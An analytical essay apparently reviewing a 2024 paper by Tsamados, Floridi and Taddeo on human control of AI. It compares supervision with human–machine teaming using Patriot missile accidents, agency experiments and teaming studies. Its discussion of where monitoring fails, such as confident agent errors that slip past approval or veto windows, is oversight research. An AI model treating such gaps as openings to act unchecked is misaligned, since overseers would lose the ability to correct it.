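# Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo on human control of AI: from supervision to teaming

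## The paper, its authors and the ideas it starts from

In *Human control of AI systems*, Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) argue that people will control newer AI systems better by working with them as teammates than by supervising them. Supervising a system means following what it is doing and stepping in when it goes wrong, and they think both tasks become too hard when the system runs on a foundation model. Developers train a foundation model, such as a large language model, on very large datasets and can adapt it to many tasks.

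The paper is a literature review that asks how well two approaches, supervisory control and human–machine teaming, suit foundation models. The journal *AI and Ethics* received the manuscript on 19 July 2023, accepted it on 27 April 2024 and published it on 28 May 2024. The review therefore covers the systems of 2023, with ChatGPT as the named example. Tsamados and colleagues consider such systems distinctive because they handle many kinds of task, take instructions in ordinary language and behave non-deterministically, so the same request can produce different answers. The case for teaming depends on AI keeping these traits. Tsamados and colleagues accept that supervision might become the main approach again if the field moved to more predictable and explainable designs.

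Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo give no search terms and no rules for which studies they included, so a reader cannot tell what they left out. One entry in their reference list is just the word "Blind", presumably a placeholder for their own earlier work, which they hid for anonymous peer review and never restored. They cite it nine times, often for claims about how unpredictable AI is. They also cite a Guardian article about AI and jobs for the statement that supervisors repeatedly lose track of what their systems are doing, and a 2005 conference paper on military networks for the tendency of language models to present fiction as fact. These claims are easy to support from other sources, but a review has only its sources for evidence, so its references are worth checking.

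Andreas Tsamados, the first author, works on a narrower version of the same problem. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, his doctoral research there concerns human control of AI in computer network operations, which means spying on, defending and attacking networks. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory supports the research. Grand Union DTP's *Andreas Tsamados*, a profile from the doctoral training partnership that funds him, describes a thesis that tests existing ideas about control in high-stakes settings and then proposes an approach based on teaming. The review looks like groundwork for that project, which would explain why it is firmer about the faults of supervision than about how to build a team. Two years after the review came out, he was still completing the doctorate, according to Efstathiou (2026) in *Fileverse*, a profile published in WIRED Greece that June.

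Mariarosaria Taddeo is Professor of Digital Ethics and Defence Technologies at the same institute. She and Alexander Blanchard had already published a comparison of definitions of autonomous weapons in 2022. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, works at Yale University's Digital Ethics Center.

As their background would suggest, Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo take most of their examples from defence and security, but they also give two reasons for the choice. First, armed forces have been automating air defences and uncrewed vehicles since the second half of the twentieth century, so there is a long record of real deployments for testing ideas about control. Second, the risks are at least as high as in other fields, so they reason that a method of control acceptable for weapons should also be acceptable in healthcare or transport.

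Both reasons are weaker than they look. The long record mostly covers older automation that followed fixed rules, so it provides plenty of evidence about supervision but very little about foundation models. Fields also differ in how much support people have, not just in how much can go wrong. A missile crew trains together, follows written procedures and answers to a commander, while a member of the public who asks a chatbot for medical advice has none of that support. A method that relies on trained crews may not work without them, even in a less dangerous setting.

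The authors date the debate on human control especially from a "2012 US executive order on autonomy in weapon systems". Their reference list shows that they mean Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which is the department's own policy, not an executive order issued by the president. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued the directive in November 2012, and the department revised it in January 2023.

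### Operational human control

The authors' central term is operational human control, which covers what one or more human operators decide and do, while an AI system is in use, to ensure that the system is effective. They call a system effective if it performs well, is safe, behaves ethically and stays within the law. The need for a human decision may be known beforehand, as when a certain type of action always requires approval, or it may arise without warning because the system has met conditions nobody prepared it for.

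This definition is demanding because control means ensuring the result. An attentive operator whose system breaks the law anyway has not, strictly speaking, exercised operational control. The definition also depends on the setting. Tsamados and colleagues allow that an unreliable system can count as controlled where its users value surprise over predictability, for example when they look for creative ideas in what a language model makes up. The definition does not specify how people and machines should divide the work, so supervision and teaming can compete as ways of meeting it.

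Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo locate the term in a framework that Ilse Verdiesen, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum published in 2021 for autonomous weapons. The framework is a grid of nine boxes, with columns for the periods before, during and after deployment and rows for three layers. The bottom row is the technical layer, which is the machine itself. The middle row is the socio-technical layer, where people and the machine interact, and the top row is the governance layer, where institutions oversee both. For a weapon, the crew's training belongs in the "before" column and the crew's report on a strike in the "after" column.

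Operational human control is the middle box, in the socio-technical layer during deployment. Verdiesen and colleagues call it "ongoing control". Tsamados and colleagues renamed it to stress the deployment phase and to make clear that they mean people controlling machines, not one machine controlling another. They cover only this phase. In the 2021 framework, the box directly above, for institutional oversight of a running system, contained no mechanism. Tsamados and colleagues suggest in a footnote that continuous auditing of AI could help to fill it.

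The restriction keeps the subject manageable, but the boxes depend on each other. A poorly trained operator will have poor control later, whether as a supervisor or as a teammate. The authors point out that foundation models also make the grid's divisions less clear. People steer these models with prompts, so human intervention is constant and takes many forms. Users fine-tune the models on new data, and providers keep releasing updates, some based on people's ratings of earlier answers. A system that changes this often keeps returning to the "before" column while it is still in use, so an account of the "during" phase alone will miss some of the points where people exert control.

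### Supervisory control

William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan wrote about supervisory control in the 1960s, while studying machines that people operate from a distance. Under Sheridan's strict definition, a person gives a computer subgoals from time to time and receives occasional reports. The computer pursues each subgoal in a continuous loop of sensing its surroundings and acting, while the person monitors it. The idea is based on an analogy with a human boss and a subordinate.

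Sheridan divides the supervisor's job into five steps. Suppose an operator sends a drone to photograph a stretch of coast:

1. **Plan.** The operator decides on the route, the height and the pictures to take.
2. **Teach.** The operator programs the plan into the drone's computer.
3. **Monitor.** During the flight the operator watches the screens for signs of failure.
4. **Intervene.** If the drone drifts off course, the operator interrupts it and sets a new goal. This step also includes the routine case in which the operator takes over once the drone has finished.
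5. **Learn.** The operator uses the experience to do better next time.

Planning and teaching mostly come before the flight, and learning mostly comes after it. That leaves monitoring and intervening for the "during" phase, and most of the authors' case against supervision concerns those two steps.

In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank, who were working on remotely operated undersea equipment, proposed a scale of ten levels of automation to describe how much a machine does alone and how much is left for its supervisor. At level 1 a person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out. At level 5 the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 it selects an action and informs the person in plenty of time to stop it. If the operator is distracted and doesn't respond, the action therefore waits at level 5 but goes ahead at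 level 6. At level 10 the computer decides whether to do the job at all and, if it does, whether to tell anyone.

The scale became popular, and the US Army, among other organisations, has used it. Sheridan later called it a rudimentary, qualitative idea and said he had never intended it as a guideline. It comes with no instructions for choosing a level to suit a setting, or for changing level when the setting changes. Although Tsamados and colleagues note that even its original authors now give it less weight, they still find it useful, mainly because it makes the boss-and-subordinate assumption easy to see.

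Writers on weapons usually prefer a coarser set of terms, which Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo take from a 2012 Human Rights Watch report by Bonnie Docherty. With a human *in the loop*, a weapon can select targets and use force only on a human command. With a human *on the loop*, it can do both by itself, supervised by an operator who can override it. With the human *out of the loop*, it does both with no human input or interaction. Levels 5 and 6 of the older scale correspond roughly to the first two. The phrases have other meanings elsewhere, which causes confusion. In machine learning, "human in the loop" often refers to people whose feedback improves a model's predictions, and OpenAI has used it for having a person review a model's outputs, though the people in these roles may not be able to stop anything.

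The idea of meaningful human control comes from the same debate over weapons. It is the requirement that people keep enough control over a system to be responsible for what it does. Tsamados and colleagues class it as a type of supervisory control and observe that it still has no agreed definition.

### Teaming

Research on human–machine teaming instead treats the machine as a partner in the task. Tsamados and colleagues quote a definition from Thomas O'Neill and colleagues, which requires at least one person working cooperatively with at least one autonomous agent. An autonomous agent here is a computer system that governs itself to some degree in how it decides, adapts and communicates. Because other writers use "teaming" for almost any interaction between a person and a machine, Tsamados and colleagues adopt a stricter definition with two conditions. Roles and tasks must shift during the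 work in response to what each team member is doing, rather than follow a division fixed in advance, and the result must come out of the members' collaboration.

If fog rolls in while the drone is flying under supervision, the operator has to notice the problem or a warning has to sound. The operator then takes over, following a procedure written in advance. In a team, the drone's software might instead report that it can no longer judge which pictures are worth taking. It could pass that choice to the operator and take on some of the operator's navigation. Nobody planned this exchange, and the operator and the software both contribute to the photographs.

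By this standard, a chatbot that drafts a letter on request is not a teammate. Nor is a very capable AI system that stops for approval at the same fixed points in every job, since its role never changes. A human can still intervene in teaming. Madni and Madni, whose 2018 account the authors also quote, require that a person be able to step in at different levels of a running process, redirect resources and revise goals. Someone can therefore stop the machine under both supervision and teaming, but teaming also allows the division of labour to change during the work.

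The strict definition also requires a machine with enough autonomy to change roles. Tsamados and colleagues say that systems built on foundation models have it, but only in one short sentence with no reference. Elsewhere in the article they describe the same systems as more dependent on people than earlier automation was, because somebody has to prompt them and check their output, and they list weak reasoning and planning among the models' limitations. These statements are compatible, since a system may adapt freely within a task and still need a person to start it and verify the outcome. But a system that plans poorly is not well suited to renegotiating who does what, so Tsamados and colleagues needed to show that the chatbots of 2023 had enough autonomy to do so.

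## The argument: why supervision fails and what teaming requires

Tsamados and colleagues begin with faults that supervision already had under older automation, and argue that foundation models make these faults worse. They propose teaming because it keeps a person contributing to the work instead of waiting for it to go wrong.

### Four limits of supervision

The best-known limit of supervision is the loss of situational awareness, an operator's understanding of what the system and its surroundings are doing and what will happen next. Supervisors who take no regular part in a task stop following it closely. When something breaks, they are slow to notice or don't know what to do. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called it one of the "ironies of automation" that the more a machine can do, the harder the job it leaves for its operator.

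A vicious cycle can follow. Operators who are out of practice lose skill, miss warning signs and grow complacent, so they lose track more often. When their organisation sees them intervening badly, it may automate more, which gives them even less practice. Tsamados and colleagues accept that simplifying the system, or restricting where it runs, would reduce surprises.

Supervision also relies on a division of labour fixed in advance. A small change in the surroundings can put a system outside the conditions its developers had in mind, and then someone has to notice and take over. In 2021 Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed writing those conditions down, including the moral ones, so that a human would intervene when the system left them. Tsamados and colleagues reply that nobody can list all the relevant conditions in a complex environment. That is true, but an incomplete list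 would still prompt someone to intervene when the system left a condition that was listed.

Over-trust also limits supervision. The longer a system has worked well, the more readily operators accept its output over their own judgement, a tendency known as automation bias. Tsamados and colleagues consider training that might keep operators' trust in line with the system's record, but set it aside because nobody has yet established a solution that works. Teaming doesn't meet that strict standard either.

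Finally, designers of supervision tend to concentrate on performance and neglect social and legal risk. In 2019, Boardman and Butcher distinguished performance control from socio-legal control. In the first, a person steps in because the system has malfunctioned or become unreliable, as when a drone photographs the wrong beach. In the second, the situation calls for a legal or ethical judgement that the system can't make and that someone has to answer for, as when the drone takes pictures through people's bedroom windows. The two aims can conflict, since a legal concern may require an operator to stop a system that is working perfectly. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, describe much the same pair as effective and meaningful human control.

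This last criticism applies at least as much to teaming. Tsamados and colleagues acknowledge that research on teaming concentrates on performance and lacks clear measures of socio-legal compliance. They call this a gap in the research rather than a fault in the approach, but a defender of supervision could say the same about supervision.

### Five problems that foundation models add

The first problem is that foundation models process too much data too quickly for a person to monitor, interpret and correct in time. But the speed that matters to a supervisor is how fast the system acts. A person can read a chatbot's answers one at a time, however much computation went into them, but can't follow an agent that takes hundreds of actions an hour.

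Supervisors also need to know when a task is beyond the machine's abilities, but Tsamados and colleagues hold that foundation models can't identify and report such tasks. Researchers have pursued the more modest aim of getting a system to flag a situation it can't handle. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a programme on this called Competency-Aware Machine Learning. Of the five problems, this one is the most likely to become outdated, because it depends on what models could do in 2023.

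Non-deterministic behaviour also makes it hard to decide beforehand which outputs should prompt an intervention. A supervisor needs an idea of normal behaviour to spot an anomaly, but a foundation model has an almost unlimited range of possible outputs. Interfaces don't solve this, because designers have to show enough of the model's state and uncertainty without overwhelming the operator, and billions of parameters determine each output.

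The remaining problem concerns the operator's sense of agency, the feeling of causing an outcome through their own actions. Studies of earlier automation found that this feeling weakens as machines do more, and that people then monitor less well and feel less responsible. Tsamados and colleagues say it is too early to tell how much foundation models weaken it, but they expect the effect to grow.

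### From negative to positive control

Tsamados and colleagues conclude that supervision provides only negative control, in which people correct the system when something goes wrong. They think this is enough for simpler automation, but for foundation models they want positive control, in which people contribute continuously to what the system does.

The case for positive control is that it keeps operators engaged. If they lose track because they have no regular part in the work, giving them one should help, and it should also strengthen their sense of agency. This is the most plausible part of the argument for teaming. But contributing takes at least as much attention as watching, so a human teammate also has trouble keeping up with a fast machine. The team needs a way to direct human attention to where it matters.

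Tsamados and colleagues set four requirements for teaming, adapted from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) by Allan Dafoe and colleagues. That research agenda identifies understanding, communication, commitment and institutions as the capabilities that help agents cooperate.

In the adapted list, understanding becomes shared representations. Each team member needs a compatible picture of the task, the roles, everyone's abilities and the boundaries of expected behaviour. This should give people control because someone who knows the boundaries can recognise when the machine crosses them. Teams build this picture through good interfaces and repeated training together.

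Communication keeps teammates' understanding of the situation up to date. A machine might report a malfunction, an action it is about to take, or its confidence in an answer, and a person might report being overloaded. Teammates can then step in or change who has authority over what.

Commitment means locking in a course of action. If an agent has committed to leaving a server alone and then changes its settings, its teammate has a clear sign of a malfunction or an attack. Conventions and norms, which develop as the team works together, shorten communication and make behaviour more familiar, so people can intervene sooner. After many deployments, a team might also have learned which conditions should automatically restrict the machine. That would help fill in the list that Siebert and colleagues wanted.

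In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, commitment mainly helps parties who have a reason to break their word. The standard case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the paper's version, two players get 1 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 1.5 and leaves the other with −0.5. Defecting gives a player more whatever the other does, so both defect and get 0. If one player can make a binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, and so cooperates. Tsamados and colleagues keep the idea of binding oneself but use it to make a teammate predictable.

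The original framework was also built mainly for coordination among several parties whose preferences all count. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* calls this "horizontal" coordination and separates it from "vertical" coordination, between a person in charge and a machine. Controlling an AI system is a vertical problem. Cooperative AI takes the agents' preferences as given and largely leaves other fields to align a machine's aims with its user's, or to control the machine if alignment fails. The four requirements may still help with control, but none of them gives the machine the right aims, and reports from a machine with the wrong aims may be misleading.

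### An illustration: 600 alerts an hour

Suppose an analyst and an AI agent defend a company's network, which raises 600 alerts an hour. The agent investigates each alert and chooses a response. One evening it mistakes a scheduled backup for data theft and chooses to disconnect the main database.

Under an approval rule, nothing happens until the analyst agrees, so the analyst can save the database by refusing. But 600 alerts an hour leave six seconds for each, too little time to find out about a backup. If the analyst spends a minute on each alert, 540 go unanswered every hour, and some of those may be real attacks. An analyst who keeps up by approving everything has the power to refuse but never uses it.

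With a veto window, the agent announces each action and carries it out after, say, 30 seconds unless the analyst objects. A new alert arrives every six seconds, so about five countdowns run at once. The analyst can still stop the disconnection, but has to pick out the right countdown in time.

When the agent and analyst work as a team, the agent handles familiar alerts and passes the ones it is unsure about to the analyst. If it passes on twelve an hour, the analyst has five minutes for each. The agent reports that it can't tell whether the transfer is a backup or a theft. The analyst has time to think, recognises the backup and keeps the database online. The analyst then takes over all database alerts for the evening, while the agent takes over a log search that the analyst had been doing.

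However, the other 588 actions go ahead without anyone considering them first. If the agent rates the theft as certain, it doesn't pass the alert on, and the analyst can prevent the disconnection only if they happen to be watching. The team therefore has good control over mistakes that the agent can flag as doubtful, but little over confident ones. That control depends on the agent's ability to recognise when it might be wrong, which Tsamados and colleagues say foundation models lack.

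A rule that the agent may never disconnect a database without approval would cover the confident mistake. A team could adopt this rule and count it as a commitment, though an approval requirement fixed in advance is also ordinary supervision. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US report, treats the level of automation and the distribution of authority as choices to make in designing a team. The 2024 review's strict definition of teaming makes supervision and teaming look more separate than they need to be in practice.

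### Opacity is a problem for teams too

The case against supervision relies on foundation models being opaque and unpredictable. Those traits also make it hard for a person to know what a machine teammate can do and predict how it will behave. Verhagen (2025), who researches human–machine teams, names opaque "black box" machines as an obstacle to effective teamwork. Tsamados and colleagues concede that shared representations are arguably the hardest of their requirements for foundation models to meet.

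Most of their five problems carry over to teaming in the same way. A model that can't recognise its limits can't communicate them to a teammate, and an interface that gives a supervisor too little information will give a teammate too little as well. Conventions might make the model's behaviour more predictable over time, but a provider's update can change the model after the team has learned to work with it. Only the loss of agency is clearly a reason to prefer teaming. To show that teaming is better overall, Tsamados and colleagues would have to show that opacity undermines it less than it undermines supervision, and they don't make that comparison.

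### Supervisors do more than correct

The label "negative control" also understates what supervision involves, because Sheridan's steps of planning, teaching and learning shape what the machine does too. Tsamados and colleagues study only deployment, so they mostly leave these steps out, and this omission accounts for part of the contrast with teaming. Even during deployment, someone who writes a detailed prompt is planning and teaching. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use "supervision" for both oversight and control, and they include control exercised in advance as well as in real time.

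Effective human–AI teams also need ways for people to understand, intervene in and correct an agent's behaviour, according to surveys cited in *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (2026). The paper notes that writers define human–AI teaming inconsistently.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose a fuller alternative in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They agree that live monitoring works badly for AI agents, because checking every action defeats the purpose of delegating and reviewing only broad patterns is too coarse to prevent harm. They would move most of the supervisor's work to before and after the agent acts. The supervisor plans and teaches beforehand, then learns from inspecting the record afterwards. The supervisor intervenes live only in cases specified in advance.

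The supervisor's main tool is a "normative agenda", a written account of the agent's purposes, the limits on its actions, the values it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and the conditions under which it must hand a decision back. Those conditions might include high stakes, an unfamiliar situation or too much uncertainty. Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. The agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week most of the refusals go to students who need supervision. The research leader sees this pattern in the week's record, though no single refusal would reveal it, and revises the agenda.

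Baum and colleagues also doubt that people can reach the necessary understanding with an AI agent by talking to it, which directly challenges the hope that shared representations will grow through interaction. A manager can ask a subordinate whether they see why something matters, and can rely on the subordinate's training and knowledge of the organisation. An AI agent has no such professional background, and a conversation may not change how it behaves later. Baum and colleagues therefore want people to state their reasons explicitly beforehand.

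Their proposal has its own weaknesses. Handing back uncertain cases works only if the agent or a separate monitor can detect the uncertainty, so confident mistakes remain a danger unless someone foresaw them. Baum and colleagues also concede that written agendas and inspection records can create an illusion of control. They think their framework makes the illusion easier to spot but doesn't prevent it.

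Boardman and McNeish, who work at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, reach a similar view about military systems. They cite Tsamados and Taddeo on the inadequacy of supervision and expect many defence systems to use teaming. But they conclude that prior or indirect control may be the only feasible option where communications fail or events move too fast for people to supervise. For example, a commander might limit where and for how long a system operates, or set conditions for aborting.

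### Necessary contribution or outside correction?

The term "positive control" doesn't specify whether the machine could have acted without the person. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify human contributions by that distinction. A contribution is constitutive if the process can't produce a decision without it, and corrective if the process runs by itself but a person can change or stop it. They compare a constitutive contribution to a gate and a corrective one to a switch. Approval at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale is constitutive, and the chance to veto at level 6 is corrective.

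Teaming provides both, in proportions that change during the work. In the network example, the analyst is a gate for the twelve alerts that the agent passes on and at best a switch for the other 588. The strict definition of teaming requires the result to come from collaboration, which makes the analyst necessary to the evening's work as a whole but not to any particular action. Someone can therefore have positive control over a job and no control over the step that does the damage. Baum and Laux point out that being a gate doesn't guarantee oversight either, because a person who approves everything without thinking is still necessary to the process.

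Baum and Laux also warn against having one person both take part in a process and oversee it, since taking part may make it harder to judge the process from outside. In one of their examples, a clinician oversees an early-warning system in intensive care, and long use has reshaped the clinician's own sense of which patients are in danger. The clinician can still override an alert, but no longer judges it fully independently. Shared representations could have the same effect in a team, because the more closely the analyst's picture of the network matches the agent's, the less likely the analyst is to notice an error in it. Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent overseer who reviews the system's overall behaviour. Tsamados and colleagues instead expect an experienced team with its own conventions to be less prone to over-trust. Neither group tests its prediction.

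### What the authors concede

Tsamados and colleagues offer teaming as a hypothesis. They think research on teaming would be useful even if AI became predictable enough for supervision to work again, because people would still need to work well with machines. That predictability might come, for example, from neuro-symbolic designs, which combine neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning.

Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo also accept that some tasks may be unsuitable for AI under any form of human control. Where people can tolerate very little risk, an AI system's unpredictable behaviour may outweigh its benefits. An organisation therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable before it chooses between supervision and teaming.

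Their largest concession is that most studies of teaming have been short laboratory simulations. Realistic trials with foundation models need computing power that many researchers can't afford. Tsamados and colleagues don't claim to know how fully a team must meet the four requirements before people can control the system reliably.

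## What accidents, experiments and tests of AI agents show

Tsamados and colleagues support their argument with accidents, psychology experiments and studies of simulated teams. Nearly all of this evidence involves machines older than foundation models. The evidence of how supervision fails is also much stronger than the evidence that a team would have done better.

### The Patriot shootings

Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo's main accident case is the Patriot, a US Army air defence system with a history of firing on friendly aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied jets and killed three aircrew. In a third incident, a US aircraft attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site.

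The first jet was a Royal Air Force Tornado, returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the British inquiry's account. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a radar symbol indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. Their equipment sent a signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed the pilot and navigator. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

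Most of the causes the inquiry identified came before that minute. The Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered missiles from around the world, not just the known threat from Iraq, so a Tornado descending to land could meet them. Instructors had taught the Patriot crew to react quickly and trust the system, but hadn't focused on false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and knew little about what else was in the air. They also lacked the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure, and nothing in the cockpit warned the aircrew. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command also traced the misidentification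 to the transponder.

The second jet was a US Navy F/A-18. Patriot missiles hit it near Karbala on 2 April and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's findings. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the air defence command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also mistook the jet for a missile. Each report made the operators at the other sites more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

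These two cases suggest different lessons for teaming. The battery in the Tornado case lacked information that others had, so better communication might have saved the aircraft. In the F/A-18 case, the operators communicated and built a shared picture, but it was wrong, and sharing it made them more confident in it. Even a team with good shared representations therefore needs someone who can question them.

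The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war and identified three shortfalls. The friend-or-foe system performed very poorly, as it already had in many training exercises. Air defence systems didn't share data well enough to give crews a common view of the sky. The Patriot also ran largely automatically, and its operators had learned to trust its software. This suited the heavy missile attacks its designers had prepared for, but in 30 days in Iraq it faced nine ballistic missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights. With about 60 batteries deployed, even a tiny error rate was dangerous. If every battery had observed every flight, they would have made about 2.5 million observations, and one mistake in a million would still have misidentified two or three aircraft.

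The Board wanted operators to have more involvement and control, which is close to what Tsamados and colleagues mean by positive control. Its findings also support their objection to fixing the division of labour in advance, since the Patriot's division suited a different kind of war. The Board also recommended repairing the friend-or-foe system, improving the data links and giving returning aircraft safe corridors, but these would help a supervisor as much as a teammate.

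The shootings fit less well with the idea that supervisors lose situational awareness because they have no regular part in the task. The crew that shot down the Tornado were at their screens and launched the missile themselves, so they lacked information more than engagement. A machine teammate might have persuaded them to wait by showing that its criteria were very broad, or that a silent transponder can be broken. No investigation tested that idea, and better training or a better display could have given them the same information.

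### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

Tsamados and colleagues also cite the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, but they overstate the case when they describe the operators in both as powerless to act. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open while a control-room light made it appear closed, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. On flight 447, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots still had working controls, but one of them held the nose up, and the crew never recognised that the aircraft had stalled. Both are classic examples of the out-of-the-loop problem, because people acted on a wrong understanding of the system.

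Accident reports explain well how a particular arrangement broke down, but investigators write them only after something has gone wrong, so they leave out the times a supervisor stepped in and prevented a disaster. The Patriot's record also looks different when its successes are included. In the same war, its crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success.

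### Experiments on feeling in control

People lose their sense of agency as machines do more, and this is the point that most clearly favours teaming. Psychologists often measure this sense indirectly, through an effect called intentional binding. People judge the time between a deliberate action and its result to be shorter than the same interval after an involuntary movement. A longer estimate therefore suggests a weaker sense of agency.

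Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used this effect in a flight simulator. Their 13 participants came from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and had no particular expertise in controlling an aircraft. They watched their aircraft follow a planned route until another aircraft appeared in the way, and then a change of heading had to avoid it. The experiment had four levels of automation:

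1. The participant chose the new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to carry it out.
2. The computer chose the heading, and the participant set it and pressed the button.
3. The computer chose and set the heading, and the participant only pressed the button.
4. The computer did everything and the participant watched.

After a delay of 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had worked. Participants estimated the delay, and after each block of nine trials they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. Each step up in automation lowered their ratings and lengthened their estimates, though the effect on estimates was not significant for the shortest delay. The two measures had a strong negative correlation, averaging −0.84, but each person's correlation came from only four pairs of numbers.

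The third level matters most for the debate about supervision because it works like an approval button. Participants felt less responsible for the result when they pressed the button after the computer had decided than when they pressed the same button after deciding themselves. A person who approves a machine's choices may therefore feel much less in control than one who helps to make them, which is a good reason to want positive control.

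But Berberian and colleagues measured how much control people felt they had, and left for later research whether people who feel more in control also perform better. They point out that the ratings matched participants' actual control, which was lower at the higher levels. None of the four levels involved teaming in the strict sense, because the computer's role stayed the same throughout each block.

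Working through a teammate might even weaken a person's sense of agency. Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence*, describe an experiment in which people felt less agency when ordered to act, and those giving the orders also felt less agency than when they acted themselves. If the same holds for instructions to a machine, someone who hands most of the work to an AI teammate could feel as detached as a supervisor.

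In *Experience of agency and sense of responsibility*, Moretto, Walsh and Haggard (2011) had participants make simple hand movements whose unpredictable consequences were either moral or merely economic. Binding was stronger when the consequences were moral, and stronger for severely bad outcomes than for moderately bad ones. Moral stakes therefore affected the sense of agency in this experiment, but Tsamados and colleagues cite it for the claims that control increases motivation and that losing agency disturbs how people attribute responsibility. They quote the second claim from page 5, although the article runs from page 1847 to 1854.

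Other citations in the same passage also look misplaced. Two quotations about automation reducing agency are cited to page 121 of David Kaber's 2018 article, which runs from page 7 to page 24. A third, about people monitoring less well as their sense of agency falls, is cited to page 120 of the 2021 oversight framework, which starts at page 137. All three probably come from Bruno Berberian's 2019 paper *Man–machine teaming: a problem of agency*, which runs from page 118 to page 123 and appears elsewhere in the reference list. These errors don't make the claims false, and the simulator experiment independently supports the claim about agency. Neither that experiment nor the one on moral outcomes tested the claim about monitoring, which matters more for safety.

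### Studies of human–machine teams

Direct evidence for teaming would come from studies in which people and machines work together. Thomas O'Neill and colleagues analysed 76 empirical studies in the largest review available to Tsamados and colleagues. They found that researchers had mostly used laboratory simulations, such as command-and-control exercises, emergency rescues and other computer games. In one common set-up, a pilot, a navigator and a photographer fly a simulated drone and photograph waypoints. This is a good way to study communication, but a team that works together for an afternoon has little time to develop the conventions that are supposed to make teaming safer.

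Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, reviewed 104 studies published between 2015 and August 2025, and cite the review by Tsamados and colleagues among earlier work. They see a shift since 2020 towards applied settings with higher stakes, although games still make up a substantial share of the literature. They still call for studies that follow teams over time and in their real surroundings, so part of the gap that O'Neill and colleagues found remains.

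Kargarnovin and colleagues conclude that teams work best when people can form accurate expectations of the AI and adjust how much they delegate as the task proceeds, which favours the strict definition of teaming. This conclusion deserves some caution because their review gives weak experiments as much weight as strong ones. They chose a systematic review partly because such reviews assess the quality of each study, but then decided that the studies were too varied to assess in this way. Researchers also examined performance more often than any other aspect, the same imbalance that Tsamados and colleagues had noticed two years earlier.

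Even on performance, the record is uneven. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains. Most of the experiments tested people using an AI tool, not teams that reassigned roles, and the AI systems are now old. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, still call the evidence mixed and highly dependent on context. In their view, a combined team can beat both people and AI working alone, but only when people know when to rely on the AI, and a badly designed combination can do worse than either.

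None of these results measures control. If a doctor accepts every diagnosis from an excellent AI system, the pair will score well, but the doctor controls nothing and nobody will catch the system's rare mistakes. A doctor who often overrules the system has more control but may score worse. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether people control the team or have stopped paying attention.

### An attempt to measure control

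Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), at the Dutch research organisation TNO, tried to measure meaningful human control, which they divide into three parts. Subjective control is whether people feel in control. To assess it, the researchers show people critical moments afterwards and ask, for example, whether they had enough time and information. Normative control is whether the team's decisions follow official guidelines, and moral control is whether those decisions follow the person's own values.

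Participants played a doctor who decided which patients got scarce hospital beds during a simulated pandemic, with new patients arriving quickly. They first worked alone and then tried three ways of working with an AI agent. In the first, the agent gave information and advice and the person made every decision. In the second, the person assigned some patients to the agent. In the third, the person gave the agent instructions beforehand and it handled all the patients by itself.

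With the first two designs, participants felt more engaged, had more control and followed the ethical guidelines more closely. With the third, they reported a lighter moral burden and found the collaboration less believable. These results are consistent with Tsamados and colleagues' view that people need to take part in the work. They also count against relying only on instructions given in advance. Baum, Kiener and colleagues would make such instructions central, but would add inspection afterwards and rules for handing cases back.

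The result is less helpful for choosing between supervision and teaming, because the first two designs both had an advantage over the third. In the first, the agent only advises, which puts it near the bottom of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and its role never changes. The second is closer to teaming, because the person divides up the patients during the work. So ordinary advice also kept people in control, at least in a simulation where they could still keep up.

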